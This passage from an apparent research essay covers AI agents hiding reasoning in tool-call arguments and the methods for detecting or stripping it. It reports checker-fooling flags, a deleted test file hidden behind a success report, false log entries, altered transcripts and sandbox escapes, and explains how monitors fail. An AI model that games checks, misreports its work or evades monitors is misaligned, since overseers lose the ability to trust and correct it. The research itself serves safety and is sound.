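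Anthropic later added a note recommending built-in reasoning over the tool in most cases. *Think Tool*, the documentation for a similar tool in Docker's agent framework, describes that tool as unnecessary for models that can already reason before they act.

Such a tool can still make a measurable difference for a model that doesn't reason first. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning switched off. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. Five agents looked for patterns, then five others each wrote a program to carry out the transformation, and the system submitted up to two answers.

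The system solved 57.5 per cent of 400 puzzles when the program-writing agents had a think tool and 51.75 per cent when they did not, a difference of 5.75 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 9.0). Without the tool, the agents wrote less, which cut the cost from 25 to 17 cents per puzzle. Moghe and Chin say they cannot tell whether the tool helped by providing a separate scratchpad or just by leading the agents to write more.

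Agents without the scratchpad tool could still reason in a field of the call that submitted a program, or in the program's comments. Moghe and Chin expected the agents to use these places, but they evidently did not make up for the loss of the scratchpad. The experiment measured success and cost, not how much reasoning moved. Counting it would have been a simple test of whether reasoning moves to the nearest available place even without training.

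### Thought fields in ordinary calls

Some frameworks add a place for reasoning to every call instead of providing a separate tool. *Explainable AI Agents* (Tzolov, 2025) describes such a feature in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java. The feature adds fields to each tool's description before the model sees it. In Tzolov's example, a user asks what to wear in Amsterdam, and the model calls a weather tool that needs only a location. The model also fills in an "innerThought" field, explaining that it needs to check the weather, and a list of "memoryNotes", recording that the user is planning an outing.

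The framework passes the extra fields to the application and can strip them out before the tool runs. The application can log the reasoning in these fields for debugging, or save it and show it to the model in later conversations.

In *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) add a "think" argument to every function, and separate thoughts for any argument that a formula rates as complex. They tested seven models on ToolBench, a set of tasks involving more than 16,000 real web services. Average success rates rose by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. The gain may have been small because the agents were already reasoning between calls.

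The design of Wei and colleagues satisfies

f′(P, think) = f(P)

where f is the original function, P is its ordinary arguments and f′ is the version with the added thought. Whatever the model writes in the thought, the function returns the same result for the same P. That makes the thought a free choice and, like a code comment, one with room for far more bits than the order of the arguments or the limit on results. Stripping the thought before the tool runs does not remove it from the model's context, unless the harness also edits its record of the call.

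The thought is labelled, so a monitor can find it, but it may not be the reason for the call. In Tzolov's example, the location argument comes before the thought. A model writes its tokens in order, so the thought can influence later steps but not the location it appears to explain. When Moghe and Chin put a reasoning field before the answer in one of their simpler baselines, accuracy rose from 15.5 to 30 per cent.

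Wei and colleagues also propose rewriting the tool descriptions so that the model's thoughts come closer to reference reasoning that matches human expectations. Thoughts can resemble a good explanation without reflecting how the model chose the tool's arguments. The method changes the descriptions, not the model's weights, but a developer who used the same measure of similarity as a training reward would be grading the reasoning directly, which carries the risks that Baker and colleagues found.

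These tools also make it harder to identify reasoning that moved into tool calls because of training pressure. Their transcripts contain many examples of models writing their reasoning in tool-call arguments. A model trained on these transcripts might learn to do the same in tools that have no thought field, even if training never rewarded it for keeping reasoning out of its chain of thought.

### Reasoning in code comments

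One developer found unrequested reasoning while building a program in which one AI model audits another's answers. The program logged every message from Claude. Anthropic's interface returns the model's reasoning in digitally signed "thinking blocks", but the developer found what looked like more reasoning outside them. Some of it was in ordinary text just before a tool call, where a model might well describe its plans to the user. The rest was in a tool call's argument, as comments in a Python script that Claude had submitted to be run.

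In the comments, Claude reasoned step by step, in plain English, about whether to convert a piece of text to another format before checking a signature. It first wrote that it should, then qualified this with "Actually, looking at the JSON". After a "Wait", it went through what the checking function does with its input and concluded that the conversion was necessary. The next line of the script loads the module that performs the conversion, so the code appears to use this conclusion.

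Three online posts report this kind of reasoning in code comments. All three come from the same software project, so they are not independent observations.

The developer suggested that Claude might be using the tool call as a scratchpad, perhaps when its instructions conflict. Claude had been told to use the checking script only on short messages but had used it on a longer one. The developer also suggested that a fault in the interface might have put reasoning in the wrong part of the message or lost the label that marked it.

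Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to an error in how it handled reasoning. After a session had been idle for too long, every later request discarded all but the most recent block of reasoning. This error deleted reasoning rather than moving it elsewhere. A fault that mislabelled whole blocks could explain the stray text before the call, but it doesn't explain the comments well, because they were inside the script, each line began with Python's comment symbol, and they led directly into the code.

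A third explanation is that interleaved thinking, which lets Claude open a new thinking block after a tool result, may have been off. Claude wrote the comments after the checking script reported a malformed signature. Without interleaved thinking, a comment would have been one of the few places left to work out what to do. Claude may also write comments like these whenever it codes, whatever the setting.

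The text outside the thinking blocks had an empty signature field, and the developer worried this might mean the text had escaped an audit. But the log prints the same fields for every part of a message, even those that don't apply, so the empty field may mean only that Anthropic does not sign ordinary text or tool calls.

Logs from a single project are not enough to decide between these explanations. Researchers would have to repeat the request many times with interleaved thinking on and off, and compare how often the comments appeared. To connect the comments with training, they would also need to compare versions of the model from before and after the relevant stage.

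The error in Claude Code hints that Claude did not routinely keep everything it needed in notes of this kind. As its reasoning disappeared, users noticed that Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. If its tool calls had held all the information it needed, losing the reasoning should have done less damage. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has reported what those calls contained.

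Unrequested content in an argument is not always reasoning. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes add invented fields to the call that edits a file in Pi, a coding agent. The edit itself is usually correct, but Pi rejects the call because the fields don't match the required format. Older Claude models did not do this. The extra fields could be a simple formatting error, and nothing suggests that later steps use them.

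### Content that seems aimed at a checker

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report that Anthropic published with the model in April 2026, describes an episode from training in which the model was told not to use macros, Python or scripts. The model wrote macros regardless. Its script began by setting a variable called `No_macro_used` to `True`, although no later line made use of that variable. Anthropic calls this an apparent attempt to fool automated checks.

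The model's written text did not mention a grader, so Anthropic examined its activations with an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes in words what the activations at a given token seem to represent. The descriptions for the variable's tokens included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Others were about how the grader might work, such as whether it would check for restrictions on the file format.

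The descriptions of the variable are weaker evidence than they first appear. Anyone who read its name and the instructions would suspect a false compliance marker, and the verbaliser might have produced much the same description from that text alone. The details about the grader's methods are harder to explain this way.

In a second episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. When its fix broke another test, the model deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed, without mentioning the deletion. The prompt had told the model that most of its reward depended on the failing tests, but the model never mentioned grading. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of the tokens, and one description mentioned a worry about being "penalized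 for deleting tests".

Anthropic checked this episode with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features. It found a feature related to knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbaliser and suspects that its autoencoders were too limited to have learned the missing feature. It did not test whether the apparent awareness of a grader affected what the model wrote.

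If the readouts are right, the model reasoned about the grader in its activations, and the script contained only the result. The variable is neither encoded nor steganographic reasoning, since anyone can read its name and compare it with the macros below it. The task resembles the office work in which a technical error exposed this model's chain of thought to the reward. Anthropic's account of the episode does not mention that error, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

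Anthropic described episodes like these two as rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an idea of how often agents undermine checks in everyday use. Zhang examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang counted an agent as evading a monitor if it weakened a review or a test of its own work without the user's permission.

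Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against written rules, which Zhang's team had refined by checking Claude's verdicts by hand. To be marked as severe, a case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a project's main version. When Claude marked a case as severe, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether the verdict should stand.

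The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9 per cent of 4,990 public sessions and in 0.0 per cent of 3,671 sessions at Transluce. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user, whose instructions contained detailed rules for code review. The rate therefore depends heavily on the user and on whether a session has any checks to evade. Many sessions had none, so the rate among those with checks must be higher than 1.9 per cent.

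The term "monitor evasion" includes many actions that agents don't hide. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts switching off a check as monitor evasion even if the agent tells the user. In one example, an agent removed a project's review requirement, merged its own code and then restored the requirement. It had told the user only that it was merging. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that skipping a check was pragmatic for a small change, which looks more like impatience than a plan to deceive.

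In a few of the cases, agents put false content in tool calls. Some agents wrote entries in execution logs that only independent agents were supposed to edit. Another agent was supposed to delegate the work, but after a helper failed, it did the work itself and marked the helper's task as a success. These entries could mislead a later reviewer, but they record false claims rather than steps in a calculation.

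Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts. The agents were trying to deceive a scorer that didn't exist but that they believed would inspect the transcripts.

Covert signalling has also appeared without training for it. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that pairs of agents with fixed weights could learn to share private information through ordinary-looking messages.

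In these cases, no one has traced a concealed computation in tool-call arguments to training. The methods used would probably have missed one. Transluce's judge looked for misconduct provable from a transcript, and an agent that kept a running value in its search limits while doing honest work would not have broken any of the judge's rules. The developer found the code comments because they were in English, and a concealed computation might not be.

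## What a monitor can detect in tool calls

A monitor's ability to find hidden reasoning in a tool call depends on what it can compare the call with. For example, a limit of 37 on a file search looks arbitrary in a single transcript, but a monitor that compares several hundred runs might find that the number correlates with one particular module.

### What each kind of monitor sees

An action-only monitor reads the agent's tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer. Many developers also let the monitor read the chain of thought. A statistical monitor looks for patterns across many runs and doesn't have to interpret any single call. Developers who hold the model's weights can also examine its activations. The table shows what each method could in principle detect.

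| Hidden content | Actions only | Reasoning and actions | Statistics over many runs | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable note in a code comment | Can read it | Can read it and compare it with the reasoning | Not needed | Not needed |
| Meaningless-looking string in a search | Can see that it is odd | Can see that the reasoning doesn't explain it | Could show what it goes with | Might show what it stands for |
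| Code in the search limit or argument order | Sees a normal call | Finds it only if the reasoning mentions it | Could find it with enough runs | Might show the stored value |
| Calculation that the agent never writes down | Sees only its effects | Sees only its effects | Sees only its effects | The only direct evidence |

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can also detect details of a tool call that the reasoning doesn't explain. For example, the agent might write that it will search the billing folder, then set a limit of 37 without explaining the number. But agents rarely explain their limits or quotation marks, so a monitor that flagged every unexplained detail would flag nearly every call.

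Activations are also hard to interpret, because an agent that suspects module 5 will probably have something about that module in its activations while it writes a search, whether or not the search's limit stands for it. Finding "module 5" in the activations would therefore not show that the call encoded it.

The available tools also do poorly on long agent tasks. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Henry adds that the outside investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. The investigators found that agents had altered about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, all in small ways. A monitor that reads transcripts needs a record that the agent can't edit.

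### How much the reasoning adds

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research behind OpenAI's December 2025 announcement on monitorability, Guan, Wang and colleagues compared what monitors can learn from each kind of text. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent cheated. It depends on the monitor as well as the agent. In their example, a faithful answer in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French. A code in the search limits would present the same problem, except that the agent might be the only one able to read it.

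Their measure is

true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that are flagged by the monitor, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that are not flagged. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that flags half the cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. The score doesn't depend on how often an agent misbehaves, so it allows a fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates.

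For the same reason, the score can make a monitor that looks for something rare seem better than it is. If both rates are 99 per cent, the score is 0.98. But if only one run in 1,000 contains a hidden code, the monitor will flag about ten honest runs for each real case, so only one flag in eleven will be right.

Guan and colleagues needed cases where they knew the right answer. In some, the coding task was impossible, so an agent whose program passed the tests must have subverted them. In others, a mathematics problem had only a few possible routes to a solution, and they checked whether the monitor could find one of them in the text. They also changed a detail of the prompt and, where the agent's behaviour changed, checked whether the monitor could tell why.

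GPT-5 Thinking did only moderately well as a monitor when it saw only the agent's actions. It did much better when it read only the chain of thought, and generally did best when it read everything. Guan and colleagues treat the action-only score as a guide to how well monitoring would work if models stopped producing readable reasoning. If reasoning moved into tool calls in plain English, an action-only monitor should do better than that score suggests, because it could read the reasoning. If the reasoning moved there in code, the score would be about right or even too high.

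Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, although it cost more to run. Monitorability was generally quite low when monitors had only actions or short chains of thought. An agent that writes only a line or two before each call, or nothing at all, is therefore the hardest to monitor, and it also has the most use for notes in its calls.

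Giving a weak monitor more time to reason improved its results, especially when it could read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped. For example, a developer could ask the coding agent why it set a limit of 37. But Yan and Hewitt found that reinforcement learning can produce habits that never appear in a model's reasoning, so the answer might not help.

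Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of the leading models of the time, which is some evidence against a general trend towards concealment. However, their tests would have detected a code in the tool-call arguments only if it made one of the properties they were testing for harder to predict.

### Averages that hide the difficult cases

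A monitor's average accuracy can be high because most of the misconduct in the test is easy to see. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, examined 1,095 cases in which an agent passed the automatic check on a command-line task without doing the intended work. In about 77 per cent of them, the agent's actions revealed the cheating. In the other 23 per cent, a monitor that saw only the actions missed the cheating, but one that also read the agent's reasoning caught it.

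In that smaller group, detection depended on what the agent wrote about its intentions. When Shiromani and Richter replaced this text with an innocent account and left every command unchanged, the monitor missed nearly all of these cases, but its overall detection rate fell by only about 25 percentage points. They recommend that developers report accuracy on the smaller group separately.

This text was the narration that agents write between their tool calls. Shiromani and Richter distinguish it from a model's hidden thinking, which an outside monitor may never see. Narration is part of the output, which developers can grade in training. A monitor's success with narration therefore doesn't show how well it would do with hidden thinking, and a harmless narration beside a tool call is weak evidence of what the model was thinking when it wrote the call.

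The monitor did better when live agents wrote their own accounts of the cheating. It caught nearly all of the cheating when its alarm threshold was set from each model's honest solutions.

A test set of ordinary cheating has no cases of reasoning in free choices, so a high score on it doesn't show whether a monitor can detect such reasoning. Results can vary greatly even among cases of the same general kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

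### Signs that monitoring is getting harder

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems might degrade. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

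According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. The report also says that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

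In another experiment, the institute had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach and do. The monitor read only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it actually made. The figure was 32 per cent for a newer model code-named DERWENT and below 15 per cent for earlier models.

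The 45 per cent leaves out the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all its runs. The institute ran these tests on a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

These escapes are not evidence of codes in tool calls, because the monitor could see the actions and failed to recognise some of them as an escape. The models may not have needed to disguise anything. The mathematics result is more relevant to hidden reasoning, since it suggests how much a model can work out between tool calls without writing anything.

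Models may also behave differently because they suspect someone is watching. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Given what Guan and colleagues found about length, the shorter reasoning alone would make those agents harder to monitor.

The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

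### Comparing many runs

If an agent hides a code in its free choices, every call can look normal, but a monitor can still detect the code by comparing runs. Suppose a developer has the coding agent attempt the same bug 200 times. In 50 runs, the agent's first search has a limit of 37, and it fixes the bug in 40 of them (80 per cent). It fixes the bug in 75 of the other 150 runs (50 per cent). Any limit from 10 to 50 should return enough results, so the limit itself should not explain the difference.

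To check whether chance could explain the gap, the developer can shuffle the 200 outcomes among the runs, measure the gap again, and repeat this thousands of times. A gap this large would appear in fewer than one shuffle in a thousand. The earlier cautions about estimation bias and about testing dozens of free choices also apply.

Training logs are a good place to look, because GRPO already samples several attempts at each task and, on average, reinforces a free choice only if it correlates with success. A developer could track this correlation for each free choice during training.

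The signal should fade once the agent uses a code reliably. If every attempt uses the limit to record the right module, every attempt benefits, and no particular limit is correlated with success. The developer would then have to compare the limits with something the agent might be storing in them, such as the module it eventually repairs.

Even a strong correlation doesn't prove that the agent read the number at a later step. An early search result might have both pointed the agent to the right module and led it to ask for more results. Or the task may have required that limit, because the file the agent needed was the 37th result.

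*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector that combines several statistics of this kind. It is meant to find secretly coordinating agents from different organisations without access to their models. The detector would estimate the mutual information between agents' behaviour and the outcome across runs, apply shuffling tests, and look for unusual wording, timing and tool-call arguments. It would use runs without collusion to set the alarm threshold, so that only a chosen fraction α of them should exceed it.

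How well this detector works is unknown. Ghanem labels every result in the paper as an illustrative placeholder, to be replaced after the experiment. The paper does derive a limit that applies to any test based on the same records:

true positive rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

Here ε is the KL divergence, in nats, between the records of normal agents and those of agents that use a code. A test's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate, α, by no more than the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, this difference is at most √(ε/2). With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, no test could catch more than 6 per cent of agents that use a code.

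The ceiling is low for a single call, but a monitor can judge many calls together. If 200 independent calls each contribute 0.005 nats, the total is 1 nat and the ceiling rises to about 72 per cent. An actual test might do much worse. Ghanem warns that a monitor that starts afresh each session would miss a message spread over several sessions, and suggests linking each agent's sessions.

A monitor that looks only at the limits can't detect an agent that sets each limit as often as it normally would, because the divergence is zero. If the monitor also learns which module was at fault, it can examine the limit and the module together. Provided that an honest agent's limits are unrelated to the module, the divergence between this agent's coded record and an honest one is exactly the mutual information between the limit and the module. An agent that stores half a bit about the module in each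 call therefore gives the monitor, on average, half a bit of evidence per call.

The monitor has to guess what the agent is storing, though. A running value in a long calculation might not match anything the developer has recorded.

### Replacing an argument and running again

A developer can test whether an agent depends on its free choices by changing them in the agent's history and checking whether its behaviour changes. This doesn't require guessing what the choices stand for. Guan and colleagues used the same logic in their tests that changed the prompt. If two sets of runs differ in only one respect, that difference must explain any change in behaviour.

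In the running example, the developer would take a transcript in which the agent has made 20 searches and change each search's limit, argument order and quotation marks to equally acceptable alternatives. The search text, folders and results would stay the same. For comparison, the developer would keep a copy with the original searches. The developer would delete the chain of thought up to that point from both versions, in case it repeats what the calls contain. The agent would then continue many times from each version. Further runs would measure the no-CoT baseline.

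Suppose the agent succeeds in 80 per cent of runs from the original calls, 50 per cent from the altered ones and 40 per cent at the baseline. Its written steps raise its success rate by 40 percentage points, and 30 of those points depend on details that should make no difference. Detecting smaller effects takes many runs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer would need about 290 runs of each version.

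A fall of this kind would show that later steps depend on the form of the earlier calls, but not that the agent had calculated anything in them, because steganographic messaging would have the same effect. The alteration itself might also make the agent less reliable, for example if an agent that always uses a limit of 20 reads a history full of unusual numbers.

The developer would do better to use replacements that the agent wrote in other runs of the same task. This keeps the history typical and allows a more specific test. If the new limit comes from a run in which the agent suspected module 2, and the agent now turns to module 2, the limit must have carried that suspicion. Schulz and colleagues' error injection worked similarly, using codes they already knew. To find step-by-step reasoning, the developer would change one call and check whether the agent's next free choices changed to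 match when it had no chain of thought in which to do the calculation.

If accuracy stayed at 80 per cent, the agent did not need those details to finish that task. It might have kept the same information in the wording of a comment, which the replacement left alone, or worked it out again in its activations. It might also use the details for something the task's success rate doesn't measure. A null result is most informative when the developer has replaced every known free choice at once and the baseline is far below normal accuracy. Otherwise, losing the hidden information might not have hurt the agent.

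That last condition is becoming harder to meet. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for OpenAI's finding that models that predict text better can also do more without a chain of thought. As the baseline rises towards normal accuracy, the test becomes unable to detect anything, so developers will need harder tasks to keep it useful.

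### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the call

A monitor may be unable to use information that is present in an agent's text. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) divides a monitor's errors into two parts. The "information gap" is the difference between what the monitor expects the agent to do, given the agent's reasoning, and what the agent would really do. The "elicitation error" is the monitor's failure to judge that behaviour correctly. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to cause most mistakes with current models, but a private code would make the information gap much larger.

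The information gap disappears if the monitor uses the agent's own model to predict what the agent will do. Anwar and colleagues say this explains an earlier finding by Stickland and Korbak, that a model trained to write steganographic reasoning was its own best monitor. The method doesn't depend on the model reporting its hidden reasoning. In the running example, the developer could calculate the probability of the agent's actual next steps after a limit of 37 and after a limit of 20. A large difference would suggest that the number carried information. This form of the replacement test would take less compute because it needs no new runs.

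Anwar and colleagues also propose training a model so that its reasoning says more about its output. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, their follow-up from October 2026, uses this reward for attempt i:

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here x is the prompt, zᵢ the reasoning, oᵢ the output, |oᵢ| the output's length in tokens, and π the probability that the model gives the output. The sum covers the reasoning from all n attempts at the same prompt. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average of the four is 0.25, so the reasoning provides log₂(0.8/0.25), or about 1.7 bits, of information about the output. Vague reasoning that fits all the outputs equally well scores zero.

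A model could cheat this reward by using a harmless phrase in its reasoning as a code for what it is about to do. *Monitorability Is Trainable* therefore also limits how far training can change which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. This makes it harder, though not impossible, for the model to give ordinary words private meanings.

The follow-up tested the method on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it from a monitor. Before the new training, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating. Afterwards it caught 37.4 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Without the limit on changes of meaning, it caught 54.5 per cent but raised false alarms in 20.1 per cent of honest cases. The version without the limit would score higher on Guan and colleagues' measure, at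 0.44 against 0.36, but a developer whose agent is usually honest would probably choose the version with it. Rewarding the model just for longer reasoning raised detection to only 3.9 per cent.

The same approach could leave less room for hidden information in a tool call. If O is the call, Z the reasoning before it and X everything the agent had read by then, the entropy of the call divides into two parts:

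H(O | X) = I(O; Z | X) + H(O | X, Z)

The last term is the part of the call that the reasoning doesn't explain. It limits how much hidden information the call can carry to someone who has already read the reasoning. Under the habits assumed earlier, the free choices in one search have an entropy of 3.09 bits. If 2 of those bits became predictable from the agent's reasoning, only about 1.1 bits would remain for a hidden value.

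The reward doesn't guarantee this, because the first term can grow as the agent's calls become more varied, with no reduction in the second. The reward also covers the whole output, and a search limit is only a token or two of it, so training might improve the explanation of the search text but not of the limit. An agent that explained every limit and quotation mark would spend much of its reasoning on trivia. The published experiments used answers and short programs, not long series of tool calls, so the effect on tool-call arguments is still a prediction. More directly, a developer who controls the harness can rewrite the free choices before the agent can read them again.

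## Rewriting tool calls to remove hidden information

A harness can rewrite a tool call in two ways. Canonicalisation uses fixed rules to convert equivalent calls into one standard form, which removes any information carried by the differences between them. Paraphrasing uses a language model to reword text while keeping its meaning, which scrambles anything hidden in the wording. Both can remove hidden information that no monitor has noticed.

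Metere's filter for agents' outgoing messages starts with fixed rules that standardise characters, spacing and the order of fields. Legitimate messages don't need to vary in these ways, so an operator can switch the rules on from the first day. Later stages replace synonyms with one standard choice, and then a model rewords the whole message. Each stage treats a wider range of messages as equivalent than the last, so it removes more information but risks more damage. Metere suggests running the riskier stages in a trial mode before letting them change messages.

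### Standard forms in the running example

In the running example, the harness could put the four arguments in alphabetical order, use double quotation marks and set every limit to 50. This would reduce the 1,968 versions of a search to one, so the 10.9 bits counted earlier would fall to zero whatever encoding the agent used.

Unlike the other two rules, the rule for the limit changes what the tool returns. Limits of 10 and 50 are equivalent only in that both return enough results for the task, and someone who knows the task has to judge whether they do. To leave the agent some choice, a developer could offer a short list of values. With only 10 and 50 allowed, the limit could carry at most 1 bit instead of 5.36. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, recommends fixed formats and closed lists of this kind for sensitive outputs.

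None of these rules affects the search text. If four strings would find the same code equally well, the agent's choice among them still carries 2 bits.

| Part of the call | Rule | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arguments | Alphabetical | 4.58 | 0 |
| Limit on results | Always 50 | 5.36 | 0 |
| Quotation mark | Always double | 1.00 | 0 |
| Search text, four good options | None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
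| Whole call | | 12.94 | 2.00 |
| 200 calls | | about 2,590 | 400 |

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) gives the general rule that if a policy accepts M alternatives with different meanings, and the sender can choose among them freely and the reader can tell them apart, the choice can carry log₂ M bits however strict the format rules are. Tailor proposes making the choice with public random numbers instead of leaving it to the agent. To do this for a search, the harness would need information that the four strings are interchangeable, which it usually lacks.

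Even the names of tools can raise this problem. One of Tailor's examples merges two messages that list their fields in different orders and use different tool names, "report" and "notify". Merging them is safe only if both names refer to the same action. In Tailor's experiments, the protocol did worst on planning and tool use, where agents had the most acceptable alternatives.

### The first test of paraphrasing

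A code comment has no standard form, so a harness has to paraphrase it, delete it or leave it alone. The founding experiment on paraphrasing as a defence comes from *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. Roger and Greenblatt first showed that a model could perform better by using a simple code. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to give answers that matched a user's politics, which it had to work out from an indirect clue about a past election. The model learned to begin each answer with one of 18 stock sentences, each standing for an election year. Its answers matched the user's politics 80 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent when it answered directly. Random opening sentences gave no improvement, so the gain came from the code. In two of the six training runs, the model did not learn to use the code accurately.

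To test paraphrasing as a defence, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that hid random messages in answers to general instructions and mathematics questions. In most of the tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them. The researchers chose a weaker paraphraser because a model as capable as the one that wrote the answers might recognise the code and preserve it. A decoder then tried to recover each message, and GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers before and after paraphrasing.

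Paraphrasing almost always left less than 2 bits of hidden information per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte. It worked best when the paraphraser could see the question and drop anything that didn't help answer it. Only the codes that harmed the answers most got more than 1 bit through.

Paraphrasing lowered the quality score on general instructions by 8 per cent, even when the answers hid nothing. On mathematics, the loss was very small compared with the difference in score between GPT-4's answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The scores are GPT-4's ratings of the answers, and Roger and Greenblatt deliberately ignored whether the final answers to the mathematics questions were correct. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a program would still run after being paraphrased.

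A rate per kilobyte can also understate how much hidden information short texts can hold. Several of the codes put the whole message in one place, such as the opening sentence, so a short comment might carry nearly as much as a long answer. If an agent wrote 200 comments of 200 characters each, a rate of 3 bits per kilobyte would allow about 120 bits in total, but 2 bits per comment would allow 400.

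Codes that looked like meaningful names were among the hardest to remove, because a paraphraser that can't tell an invented name from a real one has to keep it. Roger and Greenblatt estimate how much gets through if the paraphraser and the decoder each independently spot an n-bit message a fraction q of the time. The message arrives only if the decoder spots it and the paraphraser misses it, so the capacity is about nq(1 − q) bits. With a 30-bit message and q = 0.9, that is 2.7 bits. An agent reading its own calls might decode better than this formula implies, since it has the same weights as the writer. Penalising suspicious answers ruled out the most blatant codes, but a version designed to avoid suspicion still got about 2 bits through.

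In a post about *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt suggest judging a rate of hidden information by what the information would be used for. At 2 bits per kilobyte, a model that can read 100 kilobytes at once can receive at most 200 hidden bits, which they consider too few to explain a complex attack on an operating system. Hidden reasoning may need far fewer bits, since the packing puzzle required only 1 per step. For reasoning, the important measure is therefore the number of bits that reliably reach the next step.

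Later researchers have used paraphrasing to test for codes as well as to remove them. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes a test on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experimenters had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 of the model's correct chains of thought on mathematics problems. They then trained copies of the base model, from before reinforcement learning, on either the originals or the paraphrases. The two groups were almost equally accurate, which suggests that the exact wording of the reasoning contributed little to the model's accuracy.

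The paraphrases might have preserved part of a code. A comment on the post estimates that if paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of any code, hidden reasoning could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The chain of thought as a whole added more than 50 points. This is good evidence against extensive hidden reasoning in that model's mathematics, but it doesn't cover tool calls or later models.

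### A limit set by meaning

Perfect paraphrasing would still leave whatever information the meaning carries. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, state this as a bound. They treat writing as a choice of meaning, Φ, followed by a choice of words, W. An ideal paraphraser replaces W with new words, W′, that depend only on the meaning and the visible context, V. If M is the hidden value, then

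I(M; W′ | V) ≤ I(M; Φ | V) ≤ H(Φ | V)

The first inequality holds because M affects the new words only through the meaning, so the words can't carry more information about M than the meaning does. The second is the same limit that applied to the arguments of a call. The capacity after ideal paraphrasing is therefore at most the entropy of the meanings.

An agent that can change its habits could raise this entropy to the logarithm of the number of acceptable meanings, as with the form of a search call. The capacity is lower in practice because readers can't always recover the meaning from the words. Motwani and colleagues give the example of "she has wings", which could describe a bird or be a metaphor.

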